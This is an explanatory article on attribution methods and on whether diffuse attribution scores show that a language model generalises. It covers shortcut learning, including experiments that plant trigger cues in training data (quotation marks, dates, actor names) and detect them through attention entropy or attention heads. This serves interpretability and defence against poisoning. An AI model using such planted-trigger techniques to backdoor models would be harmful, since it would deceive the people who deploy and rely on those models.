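# Whether diffuse attribution across input tokens indicates generalisation in language models

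## What attribution scores are and how their spread is measured

Attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input an attribution score, a number representing how much that part contributed to the output. In a language model, the parts are usually tokens, the words or word fragments that make up the input text. Researchers use the scores to find out which words a prediction depends on. Many also use them to judge whether the model has learned the task or has picked up a cue that happens to work on its training data. That judgement often depends on whether a few tokens account for most of the total score or many tokens share it.

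Two imaginary classifiers, A and B, sort film reviews into positive and negative. Both give a positive label to a review that praises the acting, describes the film as fun and ends with "7 out of 10". In A, the rating receives nearly all of the attribution, while in B the attribution is spread across "outstanding", "impressed", "fun" and a dozen other words. This difference does not by itself show that A relies on a trick or that B has learned to judge reviews.

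Some real models resemble classifier A. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, built a tool that searches for a small edit to a text that changes a model's answer. In one positive film review from the IMDB dataset, changing 7/10 to 4/10 turned the answer negative, even though all the praise remained. Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, measured how often this happens in 100 IMDB reviews that contain a rating. Deleting the rating changed the answer in 9% of them. Replacing it with ten minus the rating changed 34%, and putting a 1 into positive reviews and a 10 into negative ones changed 38%. Their classifier therefore used the rating a good deal, but in most of the reviews the rest of the text was enough to keep the answer the same. Real models tend to fall between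 A and B.

Researchers are often suspicious of classifier A, and reasonably so. They usually leave the inference about B implicit, and it requires separate premises. Even if every concentrated pattern came from a shortcut, a diffuse pattern could too, unless all shortcuts rest on a few words. And a model that uses no known shortcut could still have learned the task badly.

In this literature, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but fails when the data change. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a decision rule that a model has learned but that is not expected to hold if the data shift slightly. Generalisation means correct behaviour on inputs where the shortcuts no longer hold. Good accuracy on held-out data does not establish generalisation, because held-out data usually come from the same source as the training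 data and contain the same cues. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% held-out accuracy, yet relied on words such as "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

Faithfulness is the degree to which attribution scores reflect what drives the model's output. Scores can look sensible to a reader and still be unfaithful, and the common methods have mixed results on tests of faithfulness.

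### How the methods compute a score

All the methods start from one chosen output, $f(x)$. For a classifier, this is the probability of a label, or the raw value (the logit) that the model converts into a probability. For a model that generates text, *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses the log probability of a whole output sequence, which is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. The model turns each input token $i$ into an embedding $x_i$, a vector of perhaps several hundred numbers. Some methods apply calculus to these vectors, and others delete or replace tokens and rerun the model.

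The cheapest approach uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each number in the embedding changes slightly. A token has as many gradient components as its embedding has numbers, so the analyst has to reduce them to one score. The gradient norm does this by taking the vector's length:

$$s_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \rVert_2$$

Some researchers add up the absolute values of the components instead (the L1 norm), and others take the plain mean, in which positive and negative components cancel. A norm is never negative, so it shows that the output is sensitive to a token but not whether the token counts for or against the answer.

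Input times gradient restores the sign. It multiplies each gradient component by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products:

$$s_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i$$

In a linear model the gradient is the list of coefficients, so this product is exactly what the feature adds to the output. In a deep network it is an approximation that can fail badly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the failure with a one-variable function, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so both gradient methods give no credit to the only variable. This problem is usually called saturation, and it is likely to arise in confident classifiers.

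Their remedy, integrated gradients, measures the slope along a whole path. The analyst picks a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, and averages the gradient on the way:

$$s_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5, the distance is 2, and the score is 1, which is the full change in the function. This is no accident. Integrated gradients satisfy a property that goes by the name of completeness:

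$$\sum_i s_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

In practice, the integral is approximated by a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They advise developers to check the total and add steps if it is too far from the right value.

Completeness fixes the total score but not how it is divided among the tokens, which determines the spread. That division depends on the baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a vector of zeros, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero. Other researchers use the average embedding, the padding token, or the special tokens for an unknown or masked word. None of these obviously represents the absence of a word to a language model, and each can produce different scores for the same review.

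Leave-one-out needs no calculus. It removes one token, or swaps it for a baseline token, and records the drop in the output:

$$s_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) scored words in sentiment models by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label when each word was erased. Some words had negative scores, which means the model did better without them. The most negative score for one model was for "revelatory", in a negative review that described a film as flat but with a revelatory performance. Negative scores are useful for finding errors, but they make it hard to treat the scores as shares of a whole.

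Leave-one-out can also miss the influence of redundant tokens. Suppose a classifier answers "positive" whenever a review contains "superb" or "excellent", and a review contains both. Deleting either word alone doesn't change the answer, so both score zero, even though together they determine it.

Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, deal with this by considering a token in every possible company. Start with all tokens at the baseline, restore them one at a time in a random order, and note how much the output changes when token $i$ comes back. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over all orders. Written over subsets $S$ of the $n$ tokens, with $x_S$ for the text in which only the tokens in $S$ are intact:

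$$s_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f(x_S)\big]$$

"Superb" and "excellent" now get half the credit each, because whichever word is restored first changes the output, and each comes first in half of the orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: they add up to the output, they give absent features nothing, and they never fall for a feature whose contribution has grown or stayed the same. Computing exact Shapley values takes about a million runs of the model for 20 tokens and is infeasible for a 200-token review, so software averages over a sample of the orders.

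Even two complete methods can disagree entirely about spread. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$. On the straight path from baseline to input, $x_1$ is always the smaller number, so only changes in $x_1$ affect the output, and integrated gradients assigns it all the attribution. The Shapley calculation restores the variables one at a time, and the minimum stays at zero until both are restored. Whichever variable is restored last gets all the credit, so averaging over the two orders gives each variable one half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these results is "somewhat subjective".

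LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, fits a simple model to the complicated one. It makes many copies of the text with random words missing, runs the classifier on each copy, and then fits a linear function that predicts the classifier's output from a list of ones and zeros marking which words are present. Copies that resemble the original count for more. In symbols, LIME chooses weights $w$ to minimise

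$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - w \cdot z'\big)^2$$

where $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is its list of ones and zeros, and $\pi(z)$ is the similarity weight. The fitted weights are the scores. Lundberg and Lee showed that one particular choice of $\pi$, with no limit on the number of weights, makes this regression return Shapley values.

Ribeiro and colleagues, however, keep explanations readable by allowing at most $K$ words a non-zero weight, where the user picks $K$. With $K = 10$, a 200-word review cannot have more than ten words with non-zero scores, even if the classifier relies on many more. The measured spread of these scores therefore depends partly on the user's choice of $K$.

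So it is not surprising that the methods disagree on real text. Bastings and colleagues show a film review in which the gradient norm gives "eastwood" the highest score, input times gradient gives it the lowest, and integrated gradients gives it a middling one.

### Why attention weights are something else

People often use attention weights as ready-made attribution scores, but the weights describe an intermediate step of the computation, and several other operations come between that step and the output. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each attention head computes for each token a set of weights over the tokens it can draw on. These weights are positive and sum to one, so they look like attribution scores.

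The head's result for token $i$ is $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight on token $j$ and $v_j$ is the value vector, which holds the content the head computes from token $j$. A large weight on a short vector adds little to the result. This is common because models learn to put attention on tokens that carry almost no information, called attention sinks. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token of the text often gets the most attention in 98% of the heads of LLaMA and other widely used models. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that the value vector at the sink is three to ten times shorter than a typical one in the same head.

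*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that, in several families of models that process images and text together, sinks among the image tokens take 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supply only 3% to 16% of the size of the head's output. Gemma 4 is an exception, as its sinks have value vectors of ordinary size and the model depends on them. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that a sink with a long value vector can dominate the output at many positions. Attention weights alone therefore cannot show whether a sink matters to the output.

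The choice of attention weights also matters, because a model has many layers with many heads in each, and they do different jobs. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) gave a model a football report and a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. One head put high weights on 27, 21 and 25, the three distances in the model's answer, while two others put theirs on seemingly unrelated parts of the report. Averaging over all heads has proved unreliable. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead learn how much to count each head by training on the measured effects of deleting pieces of text, so the attention weights become useful evidence about attribution only after this calibration. Tokens also influence the output by routes other than attention, as Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out for an older kind of network in which memory cells carry information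 forward.

Bastings and Filippova (2020) concluded in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that there is no compelling reason to use attention to find out which input tokens matter to a prediction, even though it conveniently gives one weight per token. That seems right for the raw weights, so a finding about the spread of attention is not by itself a finding about the spread of attribution.

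### Four measures of spread

To measure spread, the analyst first turns the scores into shares of a total by dropping the signs and dividing by the sum:

$$p_i = \frac{|s_i|}{\sum_j |s_j|}$$

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, introduced this step together with the entropy of the shares:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the attribution and reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, when all $n$ tokens have equal shares. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Bhatt and colleagues call this quantity complexity, and they meant it to measure how hard an explanation is for a person to understand. An explanation that spreads attribution evenly counts as complex "even if it is faithful". The measure was originally a standard for explanations, by which diffuse scores were worse, and its definition does not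 involve how well the model works.

Maximum entropy, $\ln n$, grows with the number of tokens $n$, so many researchers divide by it to get normalised entropy, $H / \ln n$, which runs from 0 to 1. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky et al., 2026), a comparison of attribution methods on scanned documents, does this to make inputs of different sizes comparable. Another option is the exponential of the entropy, $e^H$, which gives an effective number of tokens. If twelve tokens share the attribution equally and the rest get nothing, the effective number is 12, whatever the length of the text.

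The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, runs in the opposite direction. With the shares in ascending order, $p_{(1)}$ to $p_{(n)}$:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (2i - n - 1)\, p_{(i)}$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all $n$ tokens have equal shares and $(n-1)/n$ when one token has the entire attribution. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate scientists, uses both entropy and the Gini coefficient and warns that low entropy and high Gini both indicate a simple explanation. The top-$k$ share, a simpler measure, is the sum of the $k$ largest shares.

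Now suppose a five-token text has shares of 0.8, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. The large share contributes $0.8 \times 0.223 = 0.179$ to the entropy and the four small ones contribute $0.2 \times 2.996 = 0.599$, for a total of 0.78 nats. Dividing by $\ln 5 = 1.609$ gives a normalised entropy of 0.48. The effective number of tokens is $e^{0.78}$, about 2.2.

Next, lengthen the text to 100 tokens. One token keeps its 0.8, and the other 99 divide the remaining 0.2 equally.

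| Measure | 5 tokens | 100 tokens | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (nats) | 0.78 | 1.42 | more spread |
| Effective number of tokens | 2.2 | 4.1 | more spread |
| Normalised entropy | 0.48 | 0.31 | less spread |
| Gini index | 0.60 | 0.79 | less spread |
| Share of the top token | 0.80 | 0.80 | none |

The measures change in different directions, though all are correct. The effective number rises because more tokens now have a little of the attribution. Normalised entropy falls because it compares the attribution with the most even division possible, and 100 tokens could have divided it far more evenly than these do. A claim that one model's attributions are "more diffuse" than another's is incomplete unless it specifies the measure, at least when the texts differ in length.

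Entropy can also be calculated from attention weights, which gives attention entropy. According to the review *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), Ilinykh and Dobnik used normalised entropy to track how dispersed attention is in different heads and layers. When there is a sink, attention entropy can be a poor guide to the head's actual behaviour. For example, suppose the five shares above are one head's attention weights, with 0.8 on a sink whose value vector is a fifth as long as the others. The normalised entropy of the weights is 0.48, which makes the head look concentrated. Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector lowers the sink's share to 0.44 and raises the normalised entropy to 0.91, which is close to even.

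### What changes the number before the model comes into it

Of these influences, the treatment of signs has the largest effect on the measured spread. Miglani and colleagues gave a language model a prompt about a man named Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, FL, and computed Shapley values for five pieces of the prompt with respect to the hobbies in the continuation. For the word "cooking", the scores were −0.45 for the name, −0.27 for the city, −0.35 for the state, −0.26 for the pronoun "His" and +0.03 for the occupation. With the signs dropped, the normalised entropy of these scores is 0.90, close to perfectly even. If an analyst keeps only the positive scores, to measure support for the word, only the occupation remains and the entropy is zero. Both procedures are defensible, but the first measures how many parts of the prompt moved the output, while the second measures how many moved it towards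 this word. The gradient norm discards signs, so its spread is not directly comparable with that of a signed method.

The measured spread also depends on how words are split into tokens. Miglani and colleagues mention a tokeniser that splits "spending" into "sp" and "ending". Suppose the word with the 0.8 share in the five-token example is split in two like this and each half gets 0.4. The normalised entropy rises from 0.48 to 0.74, even though the model's reliance on the word hasn't changed. Adding the halves together brings it back to 0.48. Saifullah and colleagues instead average the scores of a word's pieces, so that long words do not gain importance merely by having more pieces. Under that rule the word counts for 0.4 against four others at 0.05, and the normalised entropy is 0.68. If the halves have opposite signs, the result also depends on when the analyst drops the signs. Scores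 of +0.6 and −0.6 total 0 if the analyst adds them before dropping the signs, and 1.2 if the analyst drops the signs first.

Classifier A has this problem. "7 out of 10" is at least four tokens. If those four get 80% of the attribution, 0.2 each, and four other tokens get 0.05 each, the normalised entropy over the eight tokens is 0.91. A model that depends overwhelmingly on the rating therefore looks diffuse, unless an analyst already suspects the rating and groups its tokens into one unit. Grouping also makes sense where deleting one token alone would leave something odd behind, such as half the name of a city, and Miglani and colleagues recommend it in those cases. But the analyst has to decide which tokens belong together, and can't tell from the shape of the scores. Deciding whether to count the special tokens that mark the start or end of a text is a smaller version of the same problem.

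Finally, input length can raise or lower normalised entropy. In the table, the 99 minor tokens shared a fixed total of 0.2, and normalised entropy fell to 0.31. Attribution methods do not necessarily keep this total fixed. If each minor token has a raw score of 0.05 regardless of input length, then at 100 tokens the minor tokens add up to 4.95, against the top token's 0.8. Normalised entropy rises to 0.95, and the effective number of tokens is 78. A little noise on every token would have this effect, and so would a little real evidence in every token.

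Inputs in standard datasets differ enough in length for this to matter. Bastings and colleagues use SST2, whose review sentences average 20 tokens, and IMDB, whose reviews are about ten times longer. Comparing raw entropy between the two would mostly measure length, and dividing by $\ln n$ removes only the part of the length effect that comes from the higher maximum entropy. To compare types of explanation, *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) keeps the same number of top-scoring items from each and computes the entropy of those items. This makes the lists equally long but ignores the lower-scoring items, where much of the spread may lie.

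The cleanest comparison of classifiers A and B uses the same reviews, the same units (whole words or agreed phrases), the same attribution method and baseline, and the same rule for handling positive and negative scores. Even then, a difference in spread could reflect how the method interacts with each network. A model that has saturated on a review produces small, noisy gradients, while a less confident model does not.

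## The view that reliance on a few words marks a shortcut

Researchers learned to distrust models like classifier A largely from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in MNLI, a standard training set for the task, and an easy way to write a contradiction is to add "not" or "never". A classifier can therefore get many answers right from such words without comparing the sentences. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He et al., 2022) cites earlier analyses in which cues such as "not", "do" and "is" explained most of the accuracy of pretrained language models such as BERT.

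A plausible mechanism supports this view. Training favours features that lower the error fastest, and a single word that predicts the label is about the simplest feature a model can learn. Once the model has learned it, learning how the words combine lowers the error only a little further. Most of the attribution should therefore fall on that word.

### Frequent words and spurious words

Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, turned this suspicion into a measurement. For each word $w$ and label $y$ in the training data they computed the local mutual information:

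$$\mathrm{LMI}(w,y) = p(w,y)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}$$

The value is high for words that are common and appear disproportionately often with one label. Du and colleagues ranked the words for each label by this value and called the top 5% the "head", which consists largely of stop words, punctuation, numbers and negations. They then applied integrated gradients to BERT's answers on the training examples. In MNLI, the word with the highest attribution belonged to the head in 25.3% of examples, at least one of the top two did in 51.3%, and at least one of the top three did in 66.0%. The figures for FEVER, a fact-checking dataset that pairs claims with evidence, were 10.8%, 26.9% and 31.4%.

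The rates that Du and colleagues regard as high should be compared with the rate for words picked at random from the text. Head words are 5% of the distinct words, but they include stop words and punctuation, which make up a large part of any English sentence. If head words made up 30% of the running text, three random picks would include at least one of them 66% of the time, which is the MNLI figure. These percentages therefore do not show much of a preference for head words.

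The location of the highest-scoring word is stronger evidence of a shortcut. In MNLI, that word came from the hypothesis in 76% of the entailment examples, 95% of the contradictions and 96% of the neutral pairs. In FEVER, it came from the claim in 84% to 99.9% of examples, depending on the label. The right answer depends on both texts, so a model that draws so heavily on one of them looks suspicious. However, Du and colleagues computed the scores only for the layers they had added on top of BERT, and those layers receive vectors in which BERT has already mixed information from both sentences. A high score for a word in the hypothesis can therefore include some influence from the premise.

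Their most direct evidence comes from an experiment that did not rely on attribution scores. They put an unusual double quotation mark at the start of the hypothesis in 10% of the entailment examples and trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the result. When they added the same mark to every hypothesis in a test set, the model answered "entailment" every time, regardless of the other words in either sentence.

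Du and colleagues also used their diagnosis to design a training method. It gives each example a shortcut degree, which is higher if one of the two top-scoring words is in the head. The degree also increases if the word scores after the first pass through the data resemble the final ones, because models tend to learn shortcuts early. A new model then learns to answer less confidently on examples with a high shortcut degree. On HANS, a test set designed to catch models that judge by word overlap, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 58.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI data stayed at 84%.

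However, when Du and colleagues shuffled the shortcut degrees among the examples, HANS accuracy still rose to 55.3%. About half of the gain therefore came from lowering confidence in general, not from targeting the examples that contained shortcuts. But on a harder subset of MNLI, the correct degrees raised accuracy from 75.4% to 77.1%, while the shuffled degrees lowered it to 73.7%.

Some words deserve a high score, as "terrific" does in a sentiment classifier. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, tried to separate genuine words from spurious ones. They first ranked words by the attention BERT gave them, averaged over a whole dataset and adjusted for rare words. Next they compared the ranking with one from another dataset for the same task, on the reasoning that "great" should matter for both films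 and restaurants but "Spielberg" should not. Finally they replaced each remaining suspect with close synonyms, which should barely change accuracy if the word is genuine. In one kitchen review, changing "bread" to "loaf" turned a negative prediction positive.

Human judges then decided whether each of the top 50 words after each step really determined the sentiment of the sentences it appeared in. The table gives the share they judged to be shortcuts.

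| Dataset | Ranking only | After comparing datasets | After swapping synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp reviews | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen reviews | 78% | 100% | 100% |

For SST-2, then, a high score on its own was almost no sign of a shortcut, and the top of the list consisted of words like "terrific", "impeccable" and "exhilarating". For kitchen products it was a good sign, because brand names such as Cuisinart and Pyrex ranked high. A defensible version of the view has to take account of which words the model relies on, and the shape of the scores leaves that out. (Wang and colleagues' scores also rank words across a dataset and do not measure the spread within any one review.)

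Masking the confirmed shortcuts during training helped a little on other kinds of review. Accuracy rose from 71.5% to 72.8% for a model trained on kitchen product reviews and tested on film reviews, but fell from 84.3% to 84.1% for one trained on film reviews and tested on electronics reviews.

### Training models to rely on more words

If dependence on a few words is the problem, training against it should improve generalisation. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, skip the sorting of genuine from spurious words and treat the three words with the highest integrated-gradients scores in each example as its shortcut words. DBR, short for divergence-based regularisation, masks those words and penalises the model if its answer changes:

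$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{JSD}\big(p_{\text{masked}},\, p_{\text{original}}\big)$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the model gives the same label probabilities with and without the three words, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

Li and colleagues accept that some of the three words may be genuine evidence for the label, since a sentence praising an excellent film loses its point without "excellent". Their preferred version therefore masks the words only some of the time, and more often when a very small model can confidently predict the label from those words alone. The small model reached 97% accuracy on MNLI, compared with 84.5% for the full BERT model on new data. The 97% figure is weak evidence that three words are enough, because the small model's test examples came from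 the training set and the procedure that chose the words had already used the correct label.

The results on shifted test sets are better evidence. Accuracy on HANS rose from 62.4% to 68.6% with no loss on ordinary MNLI data. On PAWS, which tests whether a model can tell paraphrases from sentences that merely share the same words, accuracy rose from 33.5% to 41.8%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question.

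To explain the improvement, Li and colleagues show the attribution scores for one sentence pair, "Sweeney, we are flying low" and "we are flying low to the ground". Before the treatment, most of the attribution was on "sweeney" and the answer was wrong. Afterwards, the scores were more even and the answer was right, with a probability of 0.68. They read the more uniform pattern as a sign that the model can "better grasp the semantic meaning of the text". Here they state explicitly an inference from spread to understanding that most authors leave implicit. However, it rests on one example, and the training penalised the model for depending on its three top words. Such a penalty would make the scores more even whether or not the model understood the sentences any better.

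Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, work on attention instead of attribution. They address hate-speech classifiers that label a harmless sentence hateful because it contains "girl" or "Muslim". Earlier remedies needed a list of such identity terms. Attanasio and colleagues avoid the list by rewarding the model for spreading its attention, whatever the words are.

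For each token $i$ in a layer, they average the attention weights on each token $j$ over all heads, which gives $a'_{ij}$. They pass these averages through a softmax, a function that turns any set of numbers into positive shares summing to one:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{a'_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{a'_{ik}}}$$

The entropy of these shares is $H_i$, and its average over the tokens is the layer's entropy $H^{\ell}$. The training loss is the classification loss minus a multiple of the total over the layers:

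$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_C - \alpha \sum_{\ell} H^{\ell}$$

Because training minimises $\mathcal{L}$, higher entropy helps. Attanasio and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.01 after trying five values.

The bias test uses sentences made from templates such as "I hate all ___" and "I love all ___". Each identity term appears equally often in hateful and harmless sentences, so the term doesn't help a model tell them apart. The main measure, subgroup AUC, is the chance that a hateful sentence with a given identity term gets a higher score than a harmless sentence with the same term, averaged over the identity terms. Guessing gives 50%. F1 combines precision and recall for a class, and weighted F1 averages it over both classes. In the table, the arrows run from plain BERT to BERT with the entropy term. MLMA is a collection of English tweets, 88% of them labelled hateful.

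| Artificial test sentences | Subgroup AUC | Weighted F1 | F1 for the hateful class |
|---|---|---|---|
| English misogyny data | 70.97 → 80.08 | 58.19 → 62.59 | 64.61 → 70.58 |
| Italian misogyny data | 47.30 → 48.59 | 39.72 → 40.64 | 61.17 → 62.71 |
| MLMA | 69.38 → 74.31 | 50.24 → 40.09 | 39.65 → 67.45 |
| Calling everything hateful | 50 | 33.3 | 66.7 |

The English result is the best support for the method. A competing method, which reduces the importance of listed identity terms, did nearly as well, with a subgroup AUC of 78.1, but its score fell to 68.6 when Attanasio and colleagues removed "woman" and "women" from the list. A method that needs no list doesn't have this weakness.

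The results on the other two datasets are much less encouraging. On the Italian data, neither model has an AUC better than chance. On MLMA, regularisation raises hateful-class F1 substantially, to 67.45, with a weighted F1 of 40.09. These scores are not far from the 66.7 and 33.3 that a classifier would get by calling every sentence hateful (last row). The regularised model ranks sentences better than plain BERT does, as the AUC shows, but it labels far too many of them hateful.

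Wider attention also may not have caused the English gain. The softmax is applied to averaged attention weights that already sum to one, and it flattens numbers between zero and one almost completely. With 20 tokens and all the attention on one of them, the normalised entropy after the softmax is still 0.986. Over BERT's twelve layers, going from fully concentrated to perfectly even attention would change the loss by about 0.005, while the classification loss of a model that guesses is 0.69. Such a small term can still have an effect late in training, when the classification loss is close to zero. But the regularised model also trained for a fixed 20 epochs (passes through the data), while plain BERT stopped when its validation loss stopped improving, and that difference may explain some of the gain.

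### Planted words

The firmest support for this view comes from experiments with planted cues, because the experimenter knows what the shortcut is. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) planted cues while fine-tuning models with LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. In one experiment, they inserted a single date into every training review of one class, either negative or positive, and then put dates into all 25,000 test reviews. The model trained with dates in the negative reviews classified 24,686 test reviews as negative, and the model trained with dates in the positive reviews classified 24,488 as positive. A model trained without planted dates classified 14,003 as negative and 10,997 as positive.

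The effect was weaker when only half of the reviews in one class contained planted dates. When dates made up a tenth of each of those reviews, Llama-3-8B did less than one percentage point better on test reviews with the planted dates than on clean ones. The difference was 20 points for the smallest model at rank 1.

Mateos Salles and colleagues propose low attention entropy as a warning sign. In their main example, a review with planted dates has an entropy of about 6.90, compared with about 7.60 for a clean review. They suggest investigating a dataset if the entropy for one class is consistently below 95% of the entropy for the other.

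Length alone could set off this alarm. The two figures come from different reviews, and the one with dates is shorter. If each word, punctuation mark and date counts as one unit, it has 202 units and the clean review has 304. The entropies must be in bits, since 7.60 nats would take about 2,000 equally weighted tokens. Perfectly even attention over texts of these lengths would give 7.66 and 8.25 bits, a ratio of 93%, so the alarm would go off even if attention favoured no word in either review. Depending on the tokeniser, length accounts for most of the observed gap if each date is one token, or about a third if each of the 14 dates breaks into five.

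The same positive review with only one date gives a cleaner comparison, because the tokenisation of a single date hardly matters. Dividing by the maximum for each length gives the normalised values below.

| One planted date | Entropy, dated review | Entropy, clean review | Normalised, dated | Normalised, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA rank 1 | 6.63 | 7.58 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| LoRA rank 64 | 7.05 | 7.62 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

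Some of the difference remains after the correction at rank 1, but it disappears at rank 64, where attention is slightly more even in the dated review than in the clean one. Yet in this model, with single planted dates, dependence on the date grew with rank, so the model that depended more on the shortcut had more diffuse attention, at least in this review.

Class is also a confound, because the dated review is always positive and the clean review is always negative. Measuring the positive review with and without its date would remove both problems. All four published comparisons also use the same two reviews and the same attention head of the smallest model. The experiment shows that one token can control a model's answers, but it hardly supports the 95% rule.

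Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, examined how a planted word takes effect inside a language model. They assume that shortcut behaviour means relying on isolated tokens, whereas "proper classification should involve all tokens". In two-sentence extracts from film reviews, they replaced actors' names so that one name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. Although the planted names were in only 0.3% of the training reviews, GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned to use them. Its accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when the name planted in negative reviews replaced the original one, and its accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% when the name planted in positive reviews was used.

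To find the components responsible, Eshuijs and colleagues ran the model on a review with the planted name and again with a neutral name of the same length. They then copied the output of one component from the second run into the first and measured how much the answer changed. A few attention heads in the last layers accounted for most of the effect. Early layers retrieve information associated with the name, and these late "label heads" carry it to the final position, where it pushes the answer towards one label. Copying only this pathway from reviews naming the "bad" actor into reviews with a neutral name reproduced 57% of the accuracy loss on positive reviews.

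GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its representation of the name contains nothing from later in the review. If the name comes before "but I dozed off immediately", the label heads can pick up a signal for "positive" from a position that has no information about that clause. In this sense, the model commits to a label before processing the whole review. The final answer still comes from the last position, where the rest of the text can in principle outweigh the early signal.

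From this they derived an attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution. It selects the heads whose output clearly favours one label and scores each token by

$$s_i = \sum_{(\ell,h)} A^{\ell,h}_{T,i}\;\mathrm{LD}\big(x_i^{\ell-1} W^{\ell,h}_{VO}\big)$$

Here $A^{\ell,h}_{T,i}$ is the attention weight from the last position $T$ to token $i$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$. The expression in brackets is the vector that the head would copy from that token, and LD is the amount by which this vector favours one label over the other. A token with a large attention weight scores close to zero if its vector favours neither label, which avoids the main fault of raw attention weights. Switching off the selected heads cut the average accuracy loss caused by misleading names from 30 points to 6, and changed accuracy with the original names by less than one point.

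For planted names, both a correlation and a mechanism support this view. A few tokens act through a few attention heads, and removing those heads removes most of the damage. More components took part when the names were rarer in training.

Even so, concentrated scores from Head-based Token Attribution aren't enough to show that a model used a shortcut. Eshuijs and colleagues point out that a model which reads a sentence properly may gather its conclusion at the final full stop, and the method would then give the full stop a high score. The method's scores are also more concentrated in general. On reviews without planted names, their average entropy was 3.47, compared with 4.51 for LIME and 5.26 for integrated gradients.

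### From concentrated scores to spread ones

Even if one-word shortcuts always concentrate the scores, a model with diffuse scores may be using other shortcuts. The survey by Du and colleagues lists word overlap between two texts, the position of the answer and writing style alongside single-word cues, and a model can follow some of these without giving any one word a large score. If Eshuijs and colleagues' premise that proper classification involves all tokens is right, a competent model will have diffuse scores, but an incompetent one may have them too.

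Diffuse scores could still be evidence that a model has learned the task, but the strength of that evidence depends on how common shortcuts spread over many words are. In a hypothetical set of 100 models, 40 use a one-word shortcut, 30 use a shortcut spread over many words and 30 have learned the task. If only the first group has concentrated scores, finding diffuse scores raises the chance that a model has learned the task from 30% to 50%. If 65 models used one-word shortcuts and only 5 used spread ones, the same finding would raise it to 86%. Both calculations assume that every competent model has diffuse scores, but a sentiment classifier that rightly relies on "terrific" would have concentrated ones.

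## The view that a competent model concentrates on the relevant words

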